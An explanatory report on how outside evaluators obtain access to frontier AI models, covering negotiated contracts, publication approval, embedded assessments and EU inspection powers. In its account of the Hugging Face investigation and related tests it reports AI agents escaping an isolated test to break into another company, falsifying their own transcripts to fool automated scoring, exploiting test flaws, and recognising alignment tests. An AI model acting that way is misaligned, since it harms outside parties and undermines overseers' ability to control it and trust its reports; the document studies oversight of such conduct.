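# Regulator-set and negotiated terms for outside evaluators' access to AI models

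## What are access terms, and who can set them?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The companies that train these models (developers) run their own safety tests before release, and many also let outside organisations (evaluators) test them. Evaluators include the research groups METR and Apollo Research, the security firm Irregular and the UK government's AI Security Institute. Access terms set out what an evaluator may see, how long it has, who pays, and what it may publish. Developers and evaluators mostly negotiate these terms privately for each engagement. A public authority could instead set them in advance for every developer.

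### Why outsiders test, and what they need permission for

The usual argument for outside testing is that AI companies have a conflict of interest when they test their own models. At a Stanford HAI workshop, Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence objected that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves" (*Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*). *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds that more public disclosure would not solve this, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret, so somebody independent has to look at them in private.

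*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, gives a more practical account. It lists three uses for outsiders: confirming the developer's own tests, testing the same claims by different methods, and supplying expertise or staff that the developer lacks. Supplying expertise is closer to consultancy than to oversight. A consultant's client owns the work and decides what becomes public, and such terms may be poorly suited to an evaluator meant to check the developer.

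An evaluator with no special arrangement can still buy access, send prompts and study the replies, as any customer can. That is enough for some questions. NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), a US Commerce Department report, gives the example of checking whether an application produces unlawfully discriminatory outcomes. Dangerous capabilities are harder to evaluate this way. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that filters on a public product can hide what the underlying model can do, and that rate limits can prevent an evaluator from collecting enough samples for a statistically sound result. Testing a released product also comes too late to influence its release.

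Access beyond what the public has requires the developer's consent or a law that compels the developer to grant it. The developer's servers hold the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and any unreleased versions. (Open-weight models are a partial exception, since anyone can download them and study their internals once they are released.) An evaluator that seeks further access without permission, for instance by scraping data or working around technical controls, risks legal action. NTIA lists claims for copyright infringement, breach of contract and circumvention of terms of service, and notes that a 2021 Supreme Court ruling may have narrowed the main US computer-misuse statute, though researchers still fear it.

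### The parts of an access agreement

Depth of model access gets the most attention. With black-box access, an evaluator sends inputs and sees outputs, sometimes including the chain of thought (the reasoning text a model writes before it answers). Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probability the model gave to each token (a word or piece of a word). It may also include fine-tuning, which is further training on the evaluator's own data. White-box access includes the weights, the activations (the intermediate values the network computes) and the gradients used in training. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that several evaluators could read GPT-5's chain of thought directly, which still counts as black-box access. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that outside evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access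 on a closed model.

The borders between these levels are not firm. Charnock and colleagues class a limited view of activations as grey-box access, while others would call any view of activations white-box. There is also no agreement on how deep access needs to be. About 40 specialists discussed the question at an event held by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British security think tank. According to RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, they found no shared working definition of access and judged that testing through an ordinary programming interface was becoming inadequate, partly because models may recognise a test and change their behaviour.

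An agreement also has to specify which model the evaluator gets. A checkpoint, a version saved at one point in training, may differ from the version that the developer releases. Before the launch of GPT-4o, more than 100 outside testers worked over several months with snapshots from different stages of training and safety work, according to OpenAI's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. The agreement also has to specify whether the evaluator tests with safeguards on, to see how the product behaves, or off, to see what the model could do if somebody got past them. OpenAI said in August 2026 that the UK institute ran one set of hacking tests with the cyber classifiers, filters that block dangerous requests, switched off to measure the underlying capability.

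Several other terms are easiest to see in a single case. In July 2026 OpenAI agents that were meant to be working on an isolated cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety research group, investigated on OpenAI's premises. Their report, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, sets out the terms in unusual detail:

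- Documents and logs: OpenAI handed over about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and 1.2 million entries from the message board on which the agents had coordinated. The investigators could request further data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.
- Time: the plan was two days on site. OpenAI invited the team back twice, which made six.
- Contact with staff: the team spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.
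- Computing resources: OpenAI supplied free use of one of its models for the analysis, about $400,000 worth, and raised the limits on how fast the team could use it.

An evaluator's computing resources affect its results. When the UK institute raised the budget in one hacking test from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still improving at the largest budget, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). An evaluator limited to the smaller budget would have reported lower performance.

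Confidentiality terms govern what the evaluator's staff may know and repeat. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of sensitivity, and only the researchers directly involved learn about an unreleased model, which they discuss under a codename. Publication terms govern what the evaluator may publish. Contract excerpts that OpenAI has published require an evaluator to get written approval before publishing. Redaction, the removal of particular information from the evaluator's report, gives a company less control. METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, under agreements that let each company redact its own non-public information but gave none of them a right to approve the whole report.

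OpenAI offers compensation to all its outside assessors, and some decline it. Definitions of payment differ. OpenAI counts free model use as compensation, whereas Wijk and colleagues state that they took no payment for the Hugging Face investigation, although they used the free credits.

Of the access terms, readers of a published evaluation are least likely to notice the right to withdraw. In the risk-report pilot, METR let each company leave, without the public knowing, at any point before that company approved the use of its non-public information.

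The usefulness of each term depends on the others. For example, a long list of documents is of little use to an evaluator with three days to read them. Researchers disagree about whether more generous access on one term can make up for tighter limits on another. Charnock and colleagues think it mostly cannot, because some flaws, such as a hidden backdoor, are very hard to find from outputs, however much documentation comes with them. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, find that the answer depends on the task, and that in some audits more queries or more computing can replace deeper access. The choice between fixed and negotiated terms depends partly on this question. When one term can replace another, two parties who know their own situation can agree on a trade that a general rule would miss, but an evaluator who gives up depth for time when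 the two are not interchangeable may be unable to find the flaws it was looking for.

### From free negotiation to a fixed schedule

At one end of the range, the parties negotiate all the terms, which is still the common arrangement. Brundage and colleagues describe custom contracts whose terms are rarely public and under which developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. The Frontier Model Forum's account is largely consistent with this. It says developers bring in assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", and in August 2025 it said that no prescribed standards existed.

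A voluntary industry standard gives the parties a common text to start from. One such standard, AEF-1, to which METR staff contributed (METR, 2025), covers the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. It sets "minimum operating conditions", including technical access sufficient for what the evaluation is meant to assess. Such a standard can shorten a negotiation, but it binds only those who sign up to it, and the parties still have to agree on what "sufficient" means for the model being evaluated.

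Legal minimum terms are the least that an evaluator must get under the law or a decision by an authority acting under it. The parties may agree to more. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, similarly treats 20 business days as the appropriate minimum for most model evaluations.

At the far end, a regulator sets every term and the parties may not change them. The regulator would have to settle every item in the previous section: which checkpoint, which filters are turned off, how many tokens, which logs, how many interviews, and who may redact what. It would also have to keep revising the terms. The specialists at the RUSI event thought that access once considered sufficient no longer was, and a schedule based on the older practice would have kept access at that level. Real arrangements are likely to combine fixed and negotiated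 terms, for example a fixed number of days and a negotiated redaction clause.

### Compulsion, choice of evaluator and authorship of the terms

Debates about access often conflate three questions: whether the developer must admit an evaluator, who picks the evaluator, and who writes the terms. In the Hugging Face case, the developer, OpenAI, influenced all three. No rule required it to let outsiders in. It announced that it would work with METR, as The Decoder reported. It also agreed on the scope with the investigators and added one of the seven questions they were to answer.

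Other combinations are possible. NTIA notes that the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to give researchers access to data. One organisation that wrote to NTIA proposed the Federal Reserve Bank of New York as a model. The bank embeds a team in every major bank in the city, so the authority also supplies the examiners. Stanford researchers suggested mandated access for evaluating AI models, but with the provider's consent as an intermediate step, which makes the access neither purely mandatory nor purely negotiated. A law could also require an annual audit but let the developer hire any auditor it liked and leave every term to the contract.

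The distinction between setting access terms and choosing the evaluator matters in practice. Brundage and colleagues want standardised terms of engagement so that companies cannot shop around for favourable auditors. Standard terms would stop a developer from seeking softer conditions, but it could still choose the most lenient evaluator working under them. Conversely, a regulator could appoint a demanding evaluator and let the developer limit it to three days of access through a chat window. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, draw a related distinction between which parts of a model a developer shares, how it shares them, and with whom.

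### Four tests for comparing the approaches

Evaluation quality is how likely an evaluation is to reach the right answer under given terms. An evaluation can fail by missing a dangerous capability that exists (a false negative) or by overstating one (a false positive). The cleanest way to observe quality is to experiment on models for which the truth is already known, as Goyal and colleagues do. They train a small neural network, the probe, to act as the auditor, and give it a set depth of access, number of queries, and computing capacity. This bundle of resources is written r = (r₁, …, rₖ), and P(r) is the best score that any probe design achieves with it.

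The researchers then draw curves through all the bundles with equal P(r). If one curve passes through both deep access with few queries and shallow access with many queries, an auditor can swap one for the other without lowering P(r). If the curves run parallel to the axis for one resource, more of that resource does not help. For a fairness audit, the score was the average error in estimating how far a model's predictions differed between two groups. For lie detection, it was AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest reply. P(r) is only a lower bound, because a cleverer auditor might do better with the same bundle. The fairness audits also used 1,650 small classifiers with five input features each, which are far simpler than a frontier model.

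In a real engagement, nobody knows the right answer beforehand, so the quality of an evaluation can be judged only indirectly, by the checks the evaluator was able to make. OpenAI cites METR's test of GPT-5.4, which first estimated that the model could complete tasks that take a human about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers found that some of the successes came from exploiting flaws in the test. If the access terms had allowed no time for this review, or had withheld the transcripts, the error would have gone uncorrected.

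Speed covers both how long it takes to start an evaluation and how much testing time the evaluator then has before the developer acts. One interval can shorten while the other lengthens. Wijk and colleagues reached their agreement with OpenAI on 29 July 2026 and published on 26 August, with six working days on site in between. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Published reports tend to omit the date on which talks began, and without it nobody can say how long negotiation takes.

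Gaming means meeting the letter of the access terms while making the evaluation less likely to find or report a problem. Goyal and colleagues simulated one form of it, in which a developer sometimes passes off the model's response to one input as its response to another, and found that depth of access determined how well the probe caught the substitution. Most gaming would be less technical, and the evidence for it would be in records that show whether the tested checkpoint matches the released one, how much the developer redacted, and how many evaluations were started but never published. METR now begins some reports by stating whether redactions removed anything important to its conclusions, which helps, though METR concedes that this judgment is subjective. If the terms permit silent withdrawals, outsiders cannot measure this kind of gaming, because those withdrawals leave no public record.

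Legal certainty is how well the parties can know in advance what they must do, what they may do and what follows from a breach. A workable test is to give several lawyers the same text and facts and see whether they agree. They would probably agree on "at least 20 business days" but not on "appropriate" access, the Code of Practice's general standard, and Charnock and colleagues offer their own reading of that standard only as a belief. A negotiated clause can be uncertain in a different way. If it requires written approval before publication, the evaluator knows who will decide but has little idea what the decision will be. The evaluator's main worry about a breach is a lawsuit. Several organisations asked NTIA for a safe harbour, a legal protection from liability for research into AI risks, and Brundage and colleagues would grant one only to auditors who follow established good practice.

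## What terms do evaluators get when they negotiate with developers?

Most of these contracts are private. But in November 2025 OpenAI released excerpts from agreements with evaluators that test its models before launch, and several evaluators have since described the conditions they worked under.

### Who approves what an evaluator publishes

The excerpts OpenAI released define confidential information broadly, including any model OpenAI has not released, the model's outputs, whatever the evaluator creates by using it, and the terms of the agreement. An evaluator may use its results for research and academic publication, but only if the use is non-commercial, discloses nothing confidential, and has OpenAI's written approval. Unreleased models include "versions and snapshots", so an evaluator that tested an early checkpoint appears to need permission even after the launch if the public version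 differs from the one it tested.

These restrictions have limits. In one excerpt, most confidentiality duties end two years after the disclosure, though trade secrets stay protected for longer. The same excerpt lets researchers publish non-commercial work on results from the public version. OpenAI says that it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and that payment never depends on the results. A review for accuracy can remove errors, but it also lets the developer contest findings it dislikes, and the excerpts contain no procedure for appealing a refusal.

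OpenAI described much the same practice in 2025, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, surveyed developers about outside testing. Evaluators could publish results from their own independent tests of the deployed model, but they needed approval to publish pre-release results, which were covered by a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI showed evaluators its summaries of their work before publishing them in its system cards, the safety documents it releases with new models, but it had the final say over the cards' content.

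In exchange, evaluators got access that customers could not buy. For the model o3, OpenAI offered access without safety filters and access to a "helpful-only" version, which answers harmful requests as well as harmless ones. It also gave evaluators higher query limits than the public. On request, and where technically feasible, OpenAI would keep no record of prompts or the model's replies, which protects an evaluator's private test questions.

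The approval requirement was still in force in the summer of 2026. METR (2026) opened its report on GPT-5.6 Sol with a note that it had worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the report. METR also said it had received the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, the model's raw chain of thought, and updated answers to a risk questionnaire. The note lets readers take the approval into account, though it does not make the report more independent.

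### What OpenAI asks of the tests themselves

Evaluators and developers can also negotiate the type of engagement. For its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI asked evaluators to review its methods and results rather than run their own tests. OpenAI reasoned that few organisations outside the large developers have the infrastructure for such experiments. It changed the final procedure in response to the evaluators' comments and explained why it did not adopt the other recommendations. Such reviewers can find flaws in a method but still depend on the developer for the underlying data.

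OpenAI's May 2026 playbook sets out how the company would like evaluators to test models. Much of the advice concerns the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, keeps track of its work and lets it retry after mistakes. OpenAI asks evaluators of capabilities to run at least a baseline in Codex, its own coding agent, and supplies guidance on getting the best performance out of its models. The request is technically sound because the choice of harness can affect results. On long hacking exercises, GPT-5.5 did better in a harness that condensed earlier work to keep the relevant parts in view, so an evaluator using a simpler harness would have underestimated the model. But the arrangement gives the developer some influence over how outsiders measure its product, so it matters that the playbook treats Codex as a minimum and lets evaluators add other setups.

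The playbook also says OpenAI provides reasoning traces where evaluators need them to detect deception. In a test of GPT-5.5, Apollo Research found evidence in the model's reasoning that its answers alone would not have revealed. Apollo told the model, in effect, that high scores might lead OpenAI to block its deployment, then checked whether it would underperform on purpose. The model answered correctly, but in 52% of samples its reasoning contained moderate or stronger signs that it recognised an alignment test, compared with 0% in the control condition.

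Where security and confidentiality allow, OpenAI wants published reports to specify the claim being tested, the exact system, the computing budget, and the checks for distortions such as cheating or refusals. The playbook sets no minimum for testing time, contact with staff or freedom to publish. It also leaves open how outsiders should evaluate misalignment, a model's tendency to act against its developer's intentions. Such evaluations became the main subject of OpenAI's agreements with evaluators later in the year.

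### The Hugging Face investigation

On 28 July 2026, METR published what it thinks outsiders need to investigate an incident like the attack on Hugging Face. According to The Decoder, the list included complete transcripts, interviews with staff, searches of the training data for similar incidents, and the ability to run every model involved and reproduce its behaviour. The next day, METR and Redwood Research agreed terms with OpenAI for investigating the attack.

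The agreement limited the investigation to seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the benchmark they were working on contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI had requested the last question. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agreement left out several other topics that METR had proposed: whether the behaviour belonged to a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The agreement also excluded the adequacy of OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and planned fixes. The investigators could therefore describe what had happened in some detail, but could say much less about why it happened or whether it would happen again.

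They also could not query the main model, an unreleased research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted this model after the break-in, and that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a reasonable precaution, but it ruled out any attempt to reproduce the behaviour.

The team began its first visit, which ended on 31 July, with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. It then received roughly 200 more, and the full record of the agents' message board late on the final day. In its first draft, the team said it could not draw confident conclusions. On 3 August it asked for broader data, but offered to proceed without it to save time, as long as it could describe the gaps. OpenAI accepted, saying it would need substantial extra time to assemble everything.

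After a second visit on 5 and 6 August, the team's analysis suggested that its transcripts contained a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI repeated the analysis and estimated the share at roughly 30%. It then invited the team back for 15 and 16 August and provided almost 1,200 transcripts, which it had found with a simple search similar to one the team had proposed. The investigators estimate that they finally had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

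The additional transcripts changed the findings. The team learned only during the third visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, apparently to fool the benchmark's automated scoring. At least 96 transcripts contained small tests of this kind, which an earlier search for deception had missed. Concealment was one of the seven agreed questions, so a report based on the planned two days would have lacked an important part of the answer. The case can be used to argue for or against negotiated access. The terms improved because the two parties kept talking, and a fixed allowance of two days might have ended the work too early. But the investigators had no right to the later visits or the larger set of transcripts, so OpenAI could have refused both.

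Even in six days, the investigators could not read the material by hand, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. They delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI raised their rate limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens per minute over the three visits. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack. The investigators report that it made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

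OpenAI agreed at the outset that the team could give a general description of the scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. The private version of the report contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and the team paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also commented on successive drafts, and the team changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. The published report states that, except where the text says otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

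The researchers stood by their findings, praised OpenAI's openness and called the exercise an excellent precedent. But they acknowledged in a footnote that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this possibility affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and agreeing redactions. The pressure came from METR's need to stay on good terms with the companies it evaluates, not from any clause in the agreement. Readers cannot learn from a statement about redactions how much this pressure softened the text.

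### The embedded pilot at OpenAI

During the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood also carried out an embedded evaluation at OpenAI. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from each organisation tested the company's internal system for monitoring AI agents. CNA reported that the two researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. They worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building, and OpenAI employees accompanied them on site.

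The exercise found several weaknesses. OpenAI said it had since fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators had no right to disclose independently whether it had done so. They said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

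The same two evaluators thus worked for the same developer in the same month under quite different publication terms. The difference may be justified, because a detailed account of weaknesses in a security system could help an attacker, whereas the Hugging Face report mostly described events that were over. But while that risk justifies withholding the details of a weakness, it is a weaker reason for preventing an evaluator from saying that something is missing.

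OpenAI's terms resembled those of an earlier exercise at Anthropic. METR (2026) reported in March that one of its researchers had tested how Anthropic monitors its internal agents, with substantial access to systems and help from staff. That exercise also lasted three weeks and found weaknesses, some of which Anthropic had fixed by the time METR published. Anthropic received a 26-page report, and some METR staff received a redacted version. METR judged that none of the weaknesses severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's risk report. Most people outside Anthropic, including most of the researcher's colleagues at METR, could not check that judgement.

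### The October talks over editorial control

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both made public promises that went well beyond these terms. Anthropic pledged to admit embedded evaluators and give them access comparable to an employee's, and on 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" for assessors.

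In private negotiations, however, both companies were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on, according to one person. Reuters did not name its sources, and both companies disputed parts of the account.

Anthropic replied that the description did not accurately characterise all of its discussions. Evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but for firms new to the company, Anthropic reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. An evaluator without a track record at Anthropic would therefore start with weaker publication rights, whatever the quality of its work. It would also have a reason to avoid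 offending the company while it hoped to earn better terms.

OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. It described its standard practice as redacting confidential information and allowing evaluators to disclose whether there were major redactions. The Hugging Face report fits this description, but METR's June report on GPT-5.6 Sol, which needed OpenAI's approval, and the summer's embedded pilot do not, so the practice, if it is now standard, is recent.

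The companies' main concern was that embedded staff might carry trade secrets to competitors. Reuters reported proposals to have employees watch evaluators and to bar anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. OpenAI had already used escorts in its pilot. A ban on simultaneous work could disrupt testing more, because a small number of organisations do much of it and a group such as METR works with several developers. The same information can also be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions.

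Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will be Anthropic's first evaluator under the new embedded programme. When Anthropic announced the choice in September, it said it was still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that independence and transparency were critical, because evaluators are useful only if people can trust their reports. Anthropic thus got public credit for the arrangement while outsiders could not judge how much access it involved.

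### OpenAI's four agreements of November 2026

On 16 November OpenAI announced embedded assessments by Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, and Goodfire is a company specialising in interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out common protocols for scoping the work, on-site security, disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and publication. OpenAI developed these protocols with input from the evaluators and linked the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes.

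The agreements differ a good deal. The table below combines OpenAI's descriptions, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in the newsletter thezvi, with Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. A dash means that OpenAI's description of that engagement does not specify the term. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results, and post-training is the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves.

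| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Whether models try to subvert alignment or control measures, and whether their reasoning would reveal it | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a separate assessment of monitoring awaits agreement on scope | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own post-training alignment evaluations | Monitoring, debugging and aligning models during training |
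| Length | Four months, with a team of six | – | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | – |
| Materials | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant code and training data, evaluation results, monitoring records | Checkpoints from the run, records of the model's work in training and tests, monitoring records | Selected models, the evaluations and relevant results, data on model behaviour, safety case documents | Model internals, studied through Goodfire's own platform |
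| Staff contact | Employees whom OpenAI authorises; Apollo may suggest candidates | – | Researchers who can provide context | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for the work |
| Publication | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information | Findings, after redaction, but no results on internal-only models | Lessons and findings as the work progresses |

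Apollo's publication terms are the most detailed. OpenAI may remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a published conclusion, but Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and how well readers can assess them. Apollo calls this right "meta-transparency". METR and Redwood did not have it in the summer pilot, where they could not independently disclose redactions.

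Apollo cannot publish information based on conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it (an attestation) or Apollo can establish it from another source. This protects OpenAI from having a casual or mistaken remark presented as fact. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings, which gives OpenAI some reason to answer.

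Some terms also restrict who may talk to whom. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, NPR reporting carried by Boise State Public Radio, describes a list of employees approved to talk to the evaluator Apollo. If someone not on the list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Employees who are not on the list therefore cannot privately raise concerns about the company's safety work with Apollo, although hearing such concerns is one of the main advantages of bringing in outsiders.

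METR will be able to set its own priorities within the chosen training run and design further experiments as it learns more. But the agreement covers only that run, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this scope is "less expansive" than METR's proposal, which called for a broad survey of misalignment. According to Mother Jones, METR wrote in October that evaluators conducting such experiments should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. The difference between METR's proposal and the signed agreement is one of the few public measures of how far an evaluator had to compromise.

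Goodfire's work, by contrast, is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use the findings to improve their models. Mowshowitz says it looks like contract work, and it does fit consultancy better than oversight. It may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it should not count for much as an independent check on the company.

Evaluators can also limit in advance what they will accept. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* rules out funding that would give the funder editorial control, and commits the organisation to disclosing whether a developer paid for an evaluation. Transluce had done no paid evaluations as of the policy's last update, but it does accept donations from developers' employees. In 2025, donations from OpenAI employees made up 6% of its revenue and donations from Anthropic employees made up 32%. Publishing such a policy gives an evaluator a fixed position to negotiate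 from, but the policy covers money and editorial control and cannot secure access.

### Is this employee-like access?

Many AI safety researchers said that the agreements fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. An ordinary employee, she pointed out, can talk to colleagues without first checking a list. Mother Jones adds that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of the evaluator's team. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.)

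Mowshowitz also objects that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. He notes that OpenAI cited the White House Accord in its announcement but did not mention Altman's pledge. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues why the talks were necessary, given what Altman had already promised.

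Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, replied on X that the agreements gave deep access to the sensitive tools and models that mattered most for the safety claims in question. A spokesperson told NPR that no standards yet existed for embedded evaluations and that OpenAI expected to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and could ask OpenAI for a formal statement about things they had learned informally.

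The critics have the stronger argument about whether the terms fulfil the promise of "employee-like" access. That phrase would ordinarily suggest freedom to look around and ask questions, but the published terms limit each evaluator to particular claims, models or records. OpenAI's case is stronger when the terms are compared with earlier practice. The June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol gave METR access to a model, its reasoning and a set of written answers. Under the November agreements, at least some evaluators also get training checkpoints, training data, source code and monitoring records, and have access for longer periods.

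Some of the evaluators have since expressed dissatisfaction. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 4 December 2026) reported that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, had complained that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo had already said the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, although it also called the pilot an ambitious first step. Researchers at Nightingale thought the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive result. Transluce said its own access was not comparable to an employee's.

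OpenAI and Apollo publicly disagreed about the scope of Apollo's work less than three weeks after OpenAI announced the agreement. It is not clear whether OpenAI narrowed the work after the announcement or had understood it narrowly from the start. The wording leaves room for such a dispute because OpenAI promised "selected" models and "relevant" training data, and may withhold material because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property. OpenAI agreed not to withhold anything merely because it was unfavourable, but an evaluator that has not seen the material will find it hard to tell why it was withheld.

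### Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI

Less is public about the terms other developers offer. Anthropic often gives outsiders its own risk assessments to review. METR's *Updates* list five such reviews between October 2025 and November 2026, and a test of Claude Opus 5.5 before its release. These reviewers start from the developer's account of the risk and look for gaps in it. This takes less access than an independent investigation, but it makes it harder to discover a problem the developer has not considered.

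Google and Meta, like Anthropic and OpenAI, gave METR access to their most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought, for its early 2026 risk report. They also supplied non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company before the public one.

xAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that it had commissioned no independent tests for dangerous capabilities before releasing the model in question. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI gave answers that looked more generous than OpenAI's in some respects, with no limits on queries and more than three weeks of continuous access. However, it also wrote that it "intended" to share its model with independent organisations and preferred not to name them, so outsiders had no evaluator to ask whether it had honoured those terms.

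## What access do laws and official codes already require?

The agreements described so far depend on the developer's consent. Since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to demand access without that consent. A voluntary EU code also sets out what developers should give the evaluators they hire. The United States has no comparable federal law, though a bill in the House of Representatives would require audits with a right of access. California and New York have passed laws that deal mainly with disclosure, and six companies have promised the White House to hire outside auditors.

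### The Commission's power to inspect a model

The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose AI models. The duties are heavier for models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. The Commission enforces them through its AI Office, whose powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) notes that the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the separate rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 or later. Enforcement against developers of general-purpose models went ahead.

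The Commission's mildest power is to request documents. Article 91, as reproduced in Springlex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024), lets it ask for the records the Act requires a developer to keep and for anything else it needs to assess compliance. Such a request can reveal what outside testing a developer has arranged, but it does not let anyone test the model.

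The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model when the documents are not enough to assess compliance, or when the office is investigating systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The office must first consult the AI Board, which is made up of representatives of the member states. The Commission can then request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including access to source code, and can appoint independent experts to evaluate the model. The request must state its purpose, a deadline and the fines for refusing. The AI Omnibus left this article unchanged.

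Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A developer with €20 billion in turnover could therefore be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the EU market.

### What a demand for access would contain

Article 92 left the practical arrangements to an implementing act, a set of detailed rules that the European Commission adopts under the main law. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) contains these rules. It entered into force on 10 August, about a week after the power under Article 92 took effect.

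The regulation requires the Commission to set the terms of access separately for each evaluation, in a decision that specifies the technical means, components, conditions and deadline. The access must suit the evaluation's purpose, and the options go deeper than most negotiated agreements. They include the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during use. They also include every level of access that the developer's own employees have, which OpenAI promised evaluators in September.

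Several provisions aim to ensure that evaluators can use their access in practice. The Commission may set a minimum speed and capacity for the connection, and developers must not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also require a developer to switch off logging that would record the evaluators' activity.

No court has ruled on how far these powers extend. Article 92 names programming interfaces and source code, while weights and employee-level access appear only in the implementing regulation. A developer that refused to hand over its weights might argue that the Commission had gone beyond the Act, but the Commission could reasonably reply that the Act also refers to "further appropriate technical means".

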